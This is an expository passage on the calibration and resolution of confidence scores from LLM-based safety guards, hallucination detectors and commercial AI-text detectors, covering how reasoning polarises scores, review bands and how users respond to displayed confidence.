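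Reasoning can raise accuracy and still lower recall at 1% false positives. When Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning judged safety directly, it wrongly flagged 1,095 safe inputs. Reasoning corrected 705 of these errors and introduced 63 new ones, leaving 453 false alarms. If their scores are close to 1, a higher threshold cannot remove them without also removing most of the real positives. Fine-tuning on examples with written-out reasoning widened the gap between the modes, cutting recall at 1% false positives by 15.7 points in the reasoning mode and raising it by 8.2 points in the direct mode.

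Reasoning sometimes raises recall. In hallucination detection, QwQ-32B, a model built for reasoning, had lower recall with reasoning than without it at 1% false positives (39.2% against 51.8%), but slightly higher recall at 5% (69.1% against 65.6%). On one of the six test sets, the Covid-19 questions of CovidQA, reasoning raised its recall at 1% false positives from 26.6% to 70.6%. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to QwQ-32B's low false-positive rate with reasoning, which was only 2.4% at a threshold of 0.5, so the threshold had to move very little to reach 1%. The effect depends on the model as well as the data, since Lynx-8B, a model fine-tuned to detect hallucinations, did better on the same questions without reasoning (68.8% against 57.4%).

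Chegini and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to average the scores from the two modes with equal weight. This can separate inputs that get the same score in the reasoning mode. For example, if two messages both score 0.999 with reasoning but 0.4 and 0.8 without it, their averages are 0.70 and 0.90. On CovidQA the average reached 79.2% recall at 1% false positives, better than either mode alone. In hallucination detection it matched or beat the better mode on most test sets. The gains on safety data were smaller. The average beat the direct mode by 0.1 to 1.3 points for three of the five general-purpose models, but fell short by 1.7 and 3.1 points for the other two. Averaging also requires running the model in both modes, so it takes at least as much compute as reasoning.

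The other remedy was to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least a stated percentage certain. On ToxicChat, requiring 90% certainty raised recall at a 1% false positive rate in the reasoning mode from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B, and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think, another reasoning model. The instruction affected the direct mode much less, but the direct mode still performed better overall.

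### How written reasoning fixes the answer

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) offers an explanation called implicit answer conditioning, based on models that answer questions about images. By the time the model writes its answer, its reasoning already points to one conclusion, so the next word is easy to predict. The token probability then measures how well the answer fits the reasoning, and it is high even if the reasoning is wrong. In one example, a model answered that a length was 3 inches when it was 2. Its confidence in the wrong answer rose sharply as the reasoning converged on it, and ended higher than when the same model answered without reasoning.

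The effect can be written down. Let x be the input, r a piece of reasoning and y the verdict. Over all the reasoning the model might write, the probability of the verdict is

P(y | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

When a model reasons before it answers, the token probability after one piece of reasoning r is only P(y | x, r), the probability of the label y given the input x and that reasoning. Suppose that 70% of the time the model's reasoning about a message concludes that it is unsafe, and the word "unsafe" then has a probability of 0.99. The other 30% of the time the reasoning concludes that the message is safe, and "unsafe" has a probability of 0.01. Any single reading is therefore 0.99 or 0.01, although the probability averaged over all the reasoning the model might produce is about 0.70.

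The switch to a conclusion can be abrupt. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) traced the probability of the final answer through the reasoning of several models. For gpt-oss-20b on 500 mathematics problems, this probability was close to 0 or 1 at most steps, and in most traces a single sentence moved it from one level to the other. That sentence often came after 13–23% of the reasoning for gemma-4-26B, and later for gpt-oss-20b, after 43–68%. If guard models behave similarly, the smooth average rise that Chegini and colleagues saw may consist of sudden jumps at different points.

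Repeated queries estimate the sum in the formula directly, since each query draws new reasoning. In the example, about seven answers in ten would be "unsafe". Welch and colleagues compared this agreement score with several scores computed from token probabilities, using ten answers per question on four sets of image questions. Without reasoning, the token-based scores were often best at ranking right answers above wrong ones. With reasoning, they got worse at this, even on tasks where accuracy rose, while agreement stayed reliable and often improved. The length of the reasoning does not explain the change, because longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average.

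A similar loss appears in text classification. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, tested several confidence scores on four tasks, including classifying the sentiment of film reviews and the topics of questions. They measured ranking by the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 means no ranking. In this test, reasoning removed most of the information in the token probability of the language model Qwen3-32B, lowering its score from 0.623 to 0.529, barely better than the 0.498 of random numbers. Verbalised confidence hardly changed, scoring 0.661 without reasoning and 0.659 with it.

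### A reasoning guard and a direct classifier

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found an even more extreme distribution in GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter guard model that screens text and images. The model writes about 238 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, and its verdict scores were at 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases. At 1% false positives, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

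Part of this may come from rounding. Na ran the models in bfloat16, a number format whose values between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart. If the software also stored the probabilities in that format, every score above about 0.998 would have been rounded to exactly 1.

Na's own model, ResponseGuard, has 2 billion parameters. It reads the request, the reply and any image once and computes a single score without writing any text. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was slightly higher than the reasoning guard's for detecting harmful replies (77.3 against 76.6) and lower for detecting harmful requests (75.9 against 78.7). It took 68 milliseconds to reach a verdict, while the reasoning guard took about 10 seconds. Temperature scaling reduced ResponseGuard's expected calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%.

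These scores were useful for selective prediction. When ResponseGuard declined the least confident half of the cases, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. It fell from 15.3% to 4.1% on text and from 20.1% to 8.4% on images, where the model's confidence was also lower on average. If nearly all the scores were 0 or 1, the operator would have to choose which cases to decline more or less at random, and the error rate would barely change.

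The comparison does not show that reasoning caused the difference, because the two guards also have different base models and training objectives, as Na acknowledges. One guard generates text, and the other is a classifier with its own output layer, trained on yes/no labels. Na (2026) tested the effect of reasoning on accuracy more cleanly in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, by training Llama-3.2-1B in two ways on the same 127,465 examples. One version learned to write reasoning and then the verdict, and the other to write only the verdict. Their F1 scores were 81.35 and 81.42, so reasoning did not help. Na also reports that reasoning lowers recall at strict false-positive rates, but that result comes from comparing the reasoning guard with a different kind of network. The best evidence that reasoning itself polarises the scores is still from Chegini and colleagues, who ran each model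 with and without it.

GuardReasoner-VL also shows where repeated queries stop helping. Na had the model write its reasoning five times for each input. Two independent runs reached the same verdict for 97.5% of text inputs and 92.2% of inputs with images. Five answers per text would therefore disagree on at most about 6% of the texts. The rest would all tie at full agreement, so five times the compute would not distinguish among them.

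### A handful of round numbers

The earlier GPT-4o-mini example showed that verbalised confidence can rank inputs well but take too few values. Sun and colleagues built confidence scores in seven ways for nine language models on three sets of yes/no tasks, covering reading comprehension (BoolQ), inference from one sentence to another (MNLI) and biomedical questions (PubMedQA). Malformed answers ruled out two of the 27 model-dataset pairs, leaving 25.

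Across these combinations, verbalised confidence took between 1 and 13 distinct values, with a median of six. Typically, 58% of cases had the most common value. GPT-5-nano gave practically the same confidence every time, so its operator had no choice of threshold. Verbalised confidence still ranked cases much better than one might expect from these figures. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, the area under the precision-recall curve averaged 0.80, ranging from 0.41 to 0.95 across combinations.

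Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same pattern. On SST-2, a set of 872 film-review sentences that are either positive or negative, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98%. More than half of its answers were at exactly 95%. One threshold rejected 23.6% of the answers and gave 97.9% accuracy, and the next rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%. An operator who wanted 98% would therefore have had to reject 39.7%. Across four tasks, the five most common values covered 92% of Qwen3-32B's answers and 96% of those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These shares stayed high when the models reasoned first.

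Coarse scores are especially costly at strict false-positive rates. Suppose that a guard model gives its highest level, "unsafe, 95%", to 30 of 1,000 safe messages. A threshold at that level flags 3% of the safe messages, and a threshold above it flags nothing. At 1% false positives the recall is therefore zero, however many attacks also reached 95%. Chegini and colleagues saw this happen with QwQ-32B:

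| Recall at 1% false positives, average of nine safety test sets | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Verbalised confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Verbalised confidence had a recall of zero on five of the nine test sets in the direct mode and on four with reasoning. It still ranked the inputs much as token probability did, with a rank correlation of 0.86 in the direct mode and 0.81 with reasoning. Reasoning slightly improved verbalised confidence but worsened token probability, so whether a developer should let the model reason depends on which score they use.

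When Sun and colleagues asked for confidence to three decimals in six of their combinations, the ranking got worse in all six. For GPT-4o-mini on the biomedical questions, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.936 to 0.580. The models produced more values, but the extra digits were noise. Adding random noise to the stated confidence did not help either, as coverage stayed the same in 17 of the 18 combinations where they tried it.

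### Finer scores from the same model

The digits that a model writes hold less information than the probabilities behind them. When a model writes "95", it may have given a high probability to "8" as the first digit too. Merdjanovska and colleagues use these probabilities to compute an expected value:

confidence = Σ_d 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ_d d · P(units digit = d)

Suppose the model gives the tens digit a 0.7 probability of being 9 and 0.3 of being 8, and the units digit a 0.8 probability of being 5 and 0.2 of being 0. The sum for the tens digit is 87 and the sum for the units digit is 4, so the confidence is 91 instead of 95. The formula is an approximation because the probabilities for the units digit depend on the tens digit the model actually wrote. It also assumes that each digit is a separate token.

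On SST-2, the method increased the number of distinct scores from eight to 630, and an operator could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting only 28.1% of the answers. Averaged over the four tasks, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is higher when wrong answers get lower scores than right ones, rose from 0.713 to 0.736. The expected calibration error hardly changed (0.235 and 0.234). Averaging the stated confidence over four answers gave a similar area under the curve, 0.734, but used 6.8 times as many tokens as a bare verdict, compared with 1.7 times for the method.

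Token probabilities of the verdict word also give more levels than stated confidence, but the values are crowded together. They were available for only two of the models that Sun and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini. Between 65% and 94% of cases had a confidence above 0.99, and rounding to four decimals left 24 to 91 distinct levels. After temperature scaling, with fitted temperatures between 1.9 and 6.8, there were always at least 46 levels. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of cases that an operator could automate within a 5% error budget rose from 0–5% to 63–75%.

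This gain came entirely from the spacing of the thresholds. The evaluation allowed 200 equally spaced thresholds between 0 and 1, about 0.005 apart. Logits of 6 and 8 give scores of 0.9975 and 0.9997, with no allowed threshold between them. Dividing the logits by 4 gives scores of 0.82 and 0.88, with a dozen thresholds between them. Temperature scaling keeps the order of the cases, so an operator who can set a threshold at any exact value gets the same risk-coverage curve and gains only better probabilities. However, software that accepts only two-decimal thresholds can make a good score unusable.

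Sun and colleagues obtained the most fine-grained scores by asking ten questions about each input and combining the answers with a logistic regression fitted on labelled examples. One version used paraphrases of the original question, and the other used narrower questions written by hand for each task, such as whether the two sentences share most of their words. With the narrower questions, the median number of distinct scores rose from six to 228, and the share of cases with the most common score fell from 58% to 3%.

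The regression was essential. On the sentence-inference task, a plain average of the ten narrower scores ranked the cases no better than chance, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.462, against 0.912 for the regression. The positive class was "does not follow", so a high score on a question such as "does the meaning follow?" was evidence against it and offset the other scores in the average. Reversing these scores by hand before averaging recovered only part of the loss.

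More levels did not usually improve the ranking. Compared with a single stated confidence, the narrower questions increased the area under the precision-recall curve in only four of the 25 combinations, and the paraphrases in nine. Weak models gained most. With paraphrases, Llama-3.1-8B's area rose from 0.799 to 0.952 on the inference task. Models that were already right more than 90% of the time tended to do worse. For GPT-4.1-mini on the reading questions, the area fell from 0.976 to 0.772 with the narrower questions, but only to 0.961 with the paraphrases. When a model gave constant answers, as GPT-5-nano did, even ten questions produced only one level.

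### Ties in evaluation

Scores with few levels also distort the comparisons that developers use to choose a method. The accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy on the answers a system keeps against the share of answers it rejects. A score with eight levels gives only a few points on this curve, and the evaluator has to decide how to join them. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that published evaluations often use straight lines, partly because a common function in the scikit-learn library does so. The alternative is a staircase, which keeps accuracy constant until the next threshold.

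Suppose a model gives the same answer four times out of four on 80% of the inputs, and is right on 85% of these. A threshold can then reject at most the other 20%, unless it rejects everything. By convention, the curve of accuracy against rejection rate ends at 100% accuracy when no answers are left. A straight line from the last real point to that end point averages 92.5% accuracy, over a stretch where the operator can't get more than 85%. Rejecting some of the tied answers at random would leave accuracy at 85%. The line therefore adds 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.06 to the area under the curve, and it adds most for the scores with the fewest levels.

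For Qwen3-32B, the choice reversed the order of the methods. The areas are averages over the four tasks, with ranks in brackets.

| Confidence score | Straight lines | Staircase |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four answers | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Verbalised confidence, with two guesses requested | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
| Verbalised confidence, mean of four answers | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
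| Token probability | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

Agreement among four answers fell from first place to last, and did the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which token probabilities were unavailable. Token probability had the same area under both rules for joining the points, because it takes many values, which leave almost no gaps between points. These results are compatible with Welch and colleagues' finding that agreement is reliable, because they used ten answers instead of four, questions with more possible answers, and models that reasoned first, all of which produce more disagreement to measure. A reported advantage for repeated queries means little unless the reader knows how the evaluator joined the points.

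### Two levels that separate right from wrong

A confidence score with only a few levels can still work well if those levels separate correct answers from wrong ones. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro's doubt ratings formed one cluster of almost all correct clicks and one of almost all wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve for detecting wrong clicks was 0.966. Using only the cluster each click belongs to would give about 0.97, so nearly all of the ratings' ability to rank clicks comes from the split between the clusters. An operator who accepts the low-doubt cluster automates 46% of the clicks with an error rate of 4.8%. The score gives little help in choosing more clicks to reach 60%, but 98% of the remaining clicks are wrong, so there would be little reason to automate more of them.

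The same request worked much less well with other models and on other sets of screens. On the same set, the area was 0.556 for GPT-5.4 and 0.524 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, close to chance. For Gemini itself, it was between 0.64 and 0.88 on three other sets. Averaged over all four sets, the area was 0.539 for open models specialised in computer use, 0.597 for general open models and 0.684 for the three commercial models. Gemini also got only 44.7% of the clicks right on the set where its ratings worked best, while GPT-5.4 got 87.0% right. Gemini's errors there may have been easy to recognise, which would make this result a poor guide to how its ratings perform on rarer and subtler errors. A user can find out how well the ratings work on a particular task only by checking them against a few hundred labelled answers from that task.

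### With and without token probabilities

Access to token probabilities depends on the provider and the model. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock service among the interfaces that don't return them, but Sun and colleagues got them for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so the specific model is worth checking. Anyone who runs an open model can read the probabilities directly.

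If the model's log-probabilities are available, the simplest score is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two verdict words. This difference is the logit, and storing it unrounded avoids both crowding near 1 and having only a few thresholds to choose from. If the task needs very few false positives, it is better to read the score from a direct answer, without reasoning. If reasoning makes the verdicts clearly more accurate, the average of the scores from both modes is worth testing, though it requires one extra short answer per input. When the application needs the model to state its confidence, the digit-weighting formula extracts a finer score from the same response.

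When the user can see only the model's text, the first step is to convert the stated confidence into a score for the positive class, then count the distinct scores and find the share of cases that have the most common one. If a threshold at one of these scores meets the error budget, that may be enough. Sun and colleagues recommend keeping the single stated confidence for models with accuracy above about 90%, unless the operator needs finer control over the threshold. For models with accuracy below about 85%, asking ten paraphrased questions and combining the responses by regression often improves the ranking of cases as well as the resolution of the scores. This requires ten calls per input and a set of labelled examples, of which Sun and colleagues needed at least 155.

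If a model always reasons before answering, repeated queries can replace the token probability, but only if the answers sometimes differ. Asking about each of a hundred typical inputs five times is an easy way to check. If the model almost never changes its verdict, the user can get a graded score from a second, smaller classifier whose logits are available. In Na's comparison on text, LeanGuard, a publicly downloadable guard with 395 million parameters, reached an F1 score of 82.9 in a single pass, slightly above the reasoning guards with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The large model can then give the verdict, and the small one's scores can set the order in which a person reviews the cases.

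## What users lose when few scores fall in the middle

Whoever runs a detector must let each input pass, block it, or send it to a person for review. The best choice depends on the probability p that the input is an attack and on the loss from each kind of mistake. Suppose that the loss is 100 for a missed attack, 10 for a false alarm and 5 for a review, in any unit, and that reviewers are always right.

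| Action | Expected cost | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 100p | p is below 0.05 |
| Review | 5 | p is between 0.05 and 0.5 |
| Block | 10(1 − p) | p is above 0.5 |

Passing an input costs 100p on average, blocking it costs 10(1 − p) and reviewing it costs 5, so review costs least when p is between 0.05 and 0.5. This range is the review band. An input with p = 0.1 is probably harmless but still belongs in the band, because passing it costs 10 on average and blocking it costs 9.

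The general principle is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow developed in papers of 1957 and 1970 on character recognition and on the trade-off between errors and rejections. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states it for any losses: a classifier should decline to answer when the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from declining. If both kinds of error have a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c, the classifier should decline when the probability of a positive is between c and 1 − c. Outside that range, the exact probability doesn't change the answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where an input gets the same answer whether its probability of being positive is 0.88 or 0.96.

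Polarised scores do harm when an input's true probability lies in the review band but its score lies outside, because the operator then never reviews it. They do no harm on inputs that really are clear-cut. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work in which Chow's rule performed poorly when the probability estimates contained large errors. An operator can avoid relying on the estimates by choosing the band's two thresholds from labelled data. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes methods that pick the pair of thresholds with the lowest total cost. These methods need scores that rank inputs well, but not accurate probabilities.

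Suppose two detectors each score 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, each misses 20 attacks and raises 50 false alarms. The polarised detector gives no scores between 0.05 and 0.5. The graded detector gives scores in that range to 15 of the 20 attacks it misses and to 100 harmless inputs. Its users could find those 15 attacks by reviewing 115 inputs, but users of the polarised detector have no such band to review.

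| | Polarised detector | Graded detector |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | 20, costing 2,000 | 5, costing 500 |
| False alarms | 50, costing 500 | 50, costing 500 |
| Reviews | 0 | 115, costing 575 |
| Total cost | 2,500 | 1,575 |

Both detectors are 99.3% accurate at the 0.5 threshold, so an evaluation that reports only accuracy would rate them equal. The operator of the polarised detector can't close the gap by reviewing more inputs at random. Only 20 of the 9,870 inputs it passes are attacks, so a random review saves 0.20 on average and costs 5. Imperfect reviewers reduce the graded detector's advantage but don't remove it. If they overlooked a fifth of the attacks they saw, three more would get through and the total would rise to 1,875. The graded detector also misses five attacks that score below 0.05, which no review band of this kind can catch.

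### Thresholds, queues and second opinions

Operators use middle scores to pick cases for review, and they also need them to find a threshold that meets a required false-positive rate. Some of the reasoning models and coarse stated confidences described earlier lost recall at such thresholds.

Reviewers also use scores to decide which inputs to check first. Suppose the polarised detector flagged 130 inputs, 50 of them false alarms, and reviewers have time to check only 50. If all 130 have practically the same score, the reviewers pick at random and find about 19 of the false alarms. If the false alarms had the lowest scores, the reviewers would find all of them by starting with the lowest.

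A fast model can pass its hard cases to a stronger one. The reasoning guard that Na tested takes about 10 seconds per verdict, so it would need about 28 hours to check all 10,000 inputs one after another. Running Na's fast single-pass guard on everything and the reasoning guard on only the 115 inputs in the band would take about half an hour. If the fast guard's scores are polarised, they can't be used to identify which 115 inputs to pass on.

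Developers often choose new training examples by labelling the inputs the classifier is least sure of. In the middle band of scores, about one input in eight is an attack that the detector would have missed. Among all the inputs that the polarised detector passes, about one in 490 is a missed attack, so the developer has to label about sixty times as many inputs to find each one.

### AI-text detectors with almost no middle

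Commercial detectors of AI-written text show what happens in practice when almost no scores fall in the middle. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three of them on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020 and 1,992 matching passages from each of four language models. The passages covered six genres, from restaurant reviews to novel excerpts. For each detector and genre, Jabarian and Imas used the threshold that maximized the difference between the share of AI passages caught and the share of human passages flagged. They chose these thresholds using the test passages, so the reported error rates are somewhat lower than they would be on new text.

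| Range across genres and models | GPTZero | OriginalityAI | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% | 0–0.8% |
| AI passages missed | 0–7.0% | 0–4.5% | 0–2.0% |
| Gap between mean scores of AI and human passages | 0.92–1.00 | 0.42–1.00 | 0.80–1.00 |
| Best threshold | 0.875–1.000 | 0.003–0.720 | 0.002–1.000 |

A gap of 1.00 means that practically every AI passage scored 1 and every human passage scored 0. The table omits a fourth detector, an open-source model that flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre.

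Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.000 for novels. For novels, human and AI scores were so far apart that nearly any threshold between them would have given no errors, and the calculation happened to return the highest. For restaurant reviews, the threshold had to be 0.002 to catch some low-scoring AI passages. A review that scores 0.003 then counts as AI-written, although most readers would take that score to mean a 0.3% chance that AI wrote it. Pangram still made few errors with a single threshold of 0.5 for all genres, flagging no human passage and missing between 1.3% and 2.7% of each model's passages.

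A fixed threshold hurt OriginalityAI's performance much more. At 0.5 it missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, even though it ranked nearly all of them above the human ones. With a threshold fitted to each genre, it missed less than 5% in every genre. Its scores contained the information needed to separate the texts, but a user who cut them at 0.5 would have lost much of it.

GPTZero's scores were the most polarised. It flagged 0.71% of the human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so no human passage scored between those values. Changes in its miss rate imply that only about two of the 7,968 AI passages did. The lack of middle scores matters little to a user who can accept a false alarm rate of 0.71%, but GPTZero can't meet a stricter limit and still detect AI text. A cap of 0.5% allows nine false alarms among the 1,992 human passages, and GPTZero had about 14, which apparently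 shared the top score with the AI passages. Meeting the cap meant raising the threshold above every score, so GPTZero missed all of the AI text. At a cap of 1%, it missed between 0.2% and 2.9%.

This result may not apply to the percentages on GPTZero's website. Jabarian and Imas took their scores from the field "average_generated_prob", but GPTZero's *How do I use and interpret the results from your API?* directs developers to a separate probability for each class.

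Pangram also scored few passages between 0.1 and 0.9, about 130 AI passages (1.6%) and two human ones. But its scores ranked the passages almost perfectly, so a threshold could separate every human passage from most of the AI ones. With the false positive rate capped at 0.5%, it missed at most 0.35% of any model's passages. Even so, 1,992 human passages are too few to show that a detector meets a false positive limit stricter than about 0.15%.

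The detectors were right to give few middle scores in this test, as on the easy tasks described earlier, because each passage came entirely from a person or entirely from a language model and they could tell which. The research group Epoch AI found similar results with versions of Pangram and GPTZero from June 2026, which flagged none of 495 human passages and missed at most 1% of the AI passages written from a short, plain prompt.

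In Epoch AI's third and harder test, language models saw five passages by a known author and wrote a new one in the same style. Pangram missed 30 of these 297 passages and GPTZero missed 32. Both detectors can return a verdict of "Mixed" for text that is part human and part AI, which Epoch AI counted as a miss because the passages were entirely AI-written. Twelve of Pangram's misses and six of GPTZero's were "Mixed". Neither detector gave that verdict to a human passage, so sending every "Mixed" result to a reviewer would have recovered those 18 misses without any false alarms. The detectors classified the other 44 misses as human, so the reviewer would not have seen them.

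### Edited text

Many documents have both a human and an AI author. Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools set a strict cap on false positives, so that detectors are unlikely to flag students who use a language model to fix their grammar. This works only if lightly edited texts score below fully generated ones, but they did not test edited texts.

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, had five language models polish each of 300 human-written texts. The prompts asked either for a degree of polishing, from "extremely minor" to "major", or for a set share of the words to be changed, from 1% to 75%. When Llama-2-7B made extremely minor edits, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the results as AI text, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. These rates are for detector versions from early 2025. Detectors flagged Llama-2-7B's edits more often than those of the other models, and it may have changed more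 than the prompt asked.

For most detectors, the average score also hardly changed with the amount of polishing. RoBERTa-large flagged 48% of the texts with minor edits and 52% of those with major ones. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of the texts with 1% of the words changed and 9.6% of those with 75% changed. No threshold on such scores would let a teacher allow proofreading but not rewriting.

The same problem can appear within one essay. Davalos and Yin (2024) report in *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating* that asking the writing assistant Grammarly to "improve" an essay could change the result from 100% human to 100% AI. Grammarly's spelling and grammar suggestions had only a marginal effect. One student told them that she had used only those features, and that her university still put her on probation for a year after another detector, Turnitin, flagged her essay.

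A score of 0.5 would not describe an edited essay. If everyone knows that a student wrote an essay and a language model rewrote a third of it, there is no doubt about who wrote it for a probability to measure. A detector needs another kind of output, such as a third class or an estimate of how much the model changed. GPTZero moved from two classes to three in January 2024, and Pangram now uses four, from "Fully Human" to "Fully AI-Generated". Researchers have also trained detectors to predict the degree of editing.

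### What the percentage on the screen means

A user who sees "98% AI-generated" has to work out what the 98% refers to. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, lists several possibilities: the probability that AI wrote the text, a rescaled model score, a percentile in a reference collection, the share of sentences that look AI-written, or a measure of similarity. Major detectors differ in which of these they report.

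| Detector | What its percentage refers to | How to read "30% AI" |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | Confidence that the whole text belongs to a class | A 30% chance that AI wrote the entire text |
| Pangram | Share of the text | About three pages of a ten-page paper look AI-written or AI-assisted |
| Turnitin, in 2023 | Share of the document | AI tools may have written 30% of the document |

The interpretations of Pangram and Turnitin scores come from Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) and a Turnitin FAQ (2023). Pangram advises that scores below 20% often indicate ordinary digital writing assistance, while scores above 60% often warrant a conversation with the writer. Those limits don't apply to GPTZero's percentages, because a GPTZero score of 60% describes the detector's certainty and could belong to a text written entirely by AI.

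GPTZero has tried for years to correct confusion about what its scores mean. *How the Best AI Detector Provides Interpretable Scores*, by Adam, explains that before the change to three classes, "50%" could mean either that the detector was guessing or that AI had written half the text. GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results* gives the example of an article that a person wrote and ChatGPT polished, which the detector scored as 4% AI, 57% mixed and 39% human. The detector's estimate that AI had some part in the article was therefore 61% (4% plus 57%), but a reader who noticed only the "4% AI" might conclude that AI had hardly touched it.

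Companies that pass these results on can misread them too. Gough's *AI Detection Submission Results*, a help page for a course-software company's customers, describes GPTZero's percentage as the probability that a submission contains AI content. GPTZero defines it as the probability that AI wrote the entire submission.

A note explaining the percentage may do little to help users if nearly every score is close to 0 or 100. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) showed people the same quality score for a model's explanations under different names, including a generic "AI confidence", and their behaviour followed the distribution of the numbers rather than the name. The participants were judging answers about images, so the result may not carry over to essays.

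GPTZero also reports its certainty in words. According to a GPTZero help page updated in October 2026, the detector is wrong in less than 2% of "highly confident" results, around 10% of "moderately confident" ones and at least 14% of "uncertain" ones. It generally labels a text "human" when unsure, to avoid false accusations, and the company advises treating an uncertain result as no clear signal. These labels give a teacher something close to a review band. But the error rates depend on how common AI text is among the documents, so they need correcting for each school or publication. They are also averages, and a "highly confident" verdict can still be wrong. Davalos and Yin ran GPTZero and another detector, Copyleaks, on 500 college application essays from before ChatGPT's release. The detectors flagged 1–2% of the essays, in some cases with a stated certainty of nearly 100%.

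### How people respond to confidence that is too high

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, with three options for each. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

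People who saw a confidence score of 80% followed wrong advice in 41% of cases, compared with 28% for those who saw the accurate 70%. The AI's help raised their accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for the other group. Only 26% noticed that the AI was overconfident. Ten points is a modest error compared with those of the classifiers described so far, which suggests that polarised scores could do more harm.

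Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 126 people who learned whether the AI's confidence was accurate and got feedback on each answer during a practice phase. This time 74% noticed the overconfidence and fewer followed wrong advice. But they also trusted the AI's predictions less and rejected more of its good advice, so the final results did not improve.

Users may do better with more practice. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI's answers were right using only its displayed confidence, and were told the truth after each of 50 rounds. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with an AI whose confidence was not inflated (62% to 86%). In effect, participants learned to raise the confidence they required before judging an answer right from 50% to about 75%.

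They could do this because the AI's scores still ranked its answers. Right answers had an average logit of 2 and wrong ones an average of 0, and a perfect observer could have told them apart 97% of the time. If the averages had been 8 and 6, the gap would have been the same, but the display, which rounded to the nearest 10%, would have shown 100% for both. Practice could not then have raised accuracy above 50%. Practice also requires feedback, and a teacher who sees "98% AI" on an essay rarely finds out for certain whether the detector was right.

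In a fourth version of the experiment, the AI was more often right when it reported low confidence, and 44% of participants failed to learn this pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in the other versions. A detector that gives higher confidence scores to its wrong answers than to its correct ones could therefore mislead even its regular users.

Confidence scores can fail when people need them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) paired 23 expert quiz players with 16 AI agents in 24 matches. When a player and an agent disagreed, the agent's reported confidence was barely better than chance. The teams still beat both the players and the agents working alone, and players followed misleading advice in only 1.7% of the cases where they could have. Experts can therefore partly make up for poor confidence scores with their own knowledge, but few people have comparable expertise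 in telling who wrote an essay.

Low scores change people's behaviour more than high ones do. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, low displayed confidence made participants agree with the AI less and take longer over their diagnoses, while high confidence raised trust only slightly. A system that never shows low confidence gives people no such prompt to slow down. It may also affect how sure people are of themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's own confidence moves towards the confidence the AI displays. This improved the judgement of people who had been too unsure of themselves, but an AI that always shows 99% would raise everyone's confidence, including that of people who were already too sure.

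### When a plain verdict serves users better

Some of these findings suggest that users don't need to see the score. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran an online fact-checking experiment on how to divide work between people and an AI. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information, and they put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people, who were shown the AI's prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from choosing the right cases to automate, and showing the prediction added almost nothing.

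Interface designers have similar reasons for hiding the number. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends translating confidence into familiar ideas, such as categories or suggested actions, because a bare value doesn't necessarily help people interpret a result. It makes an exception for settings where people expect statistical information. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, quote the researcher Chaka's argument that any AI percentage, however small, damages the reputation of an essay and the student who wrote it. A verdict of "no sign of AI writing" carries less of that risk than "6% AI".

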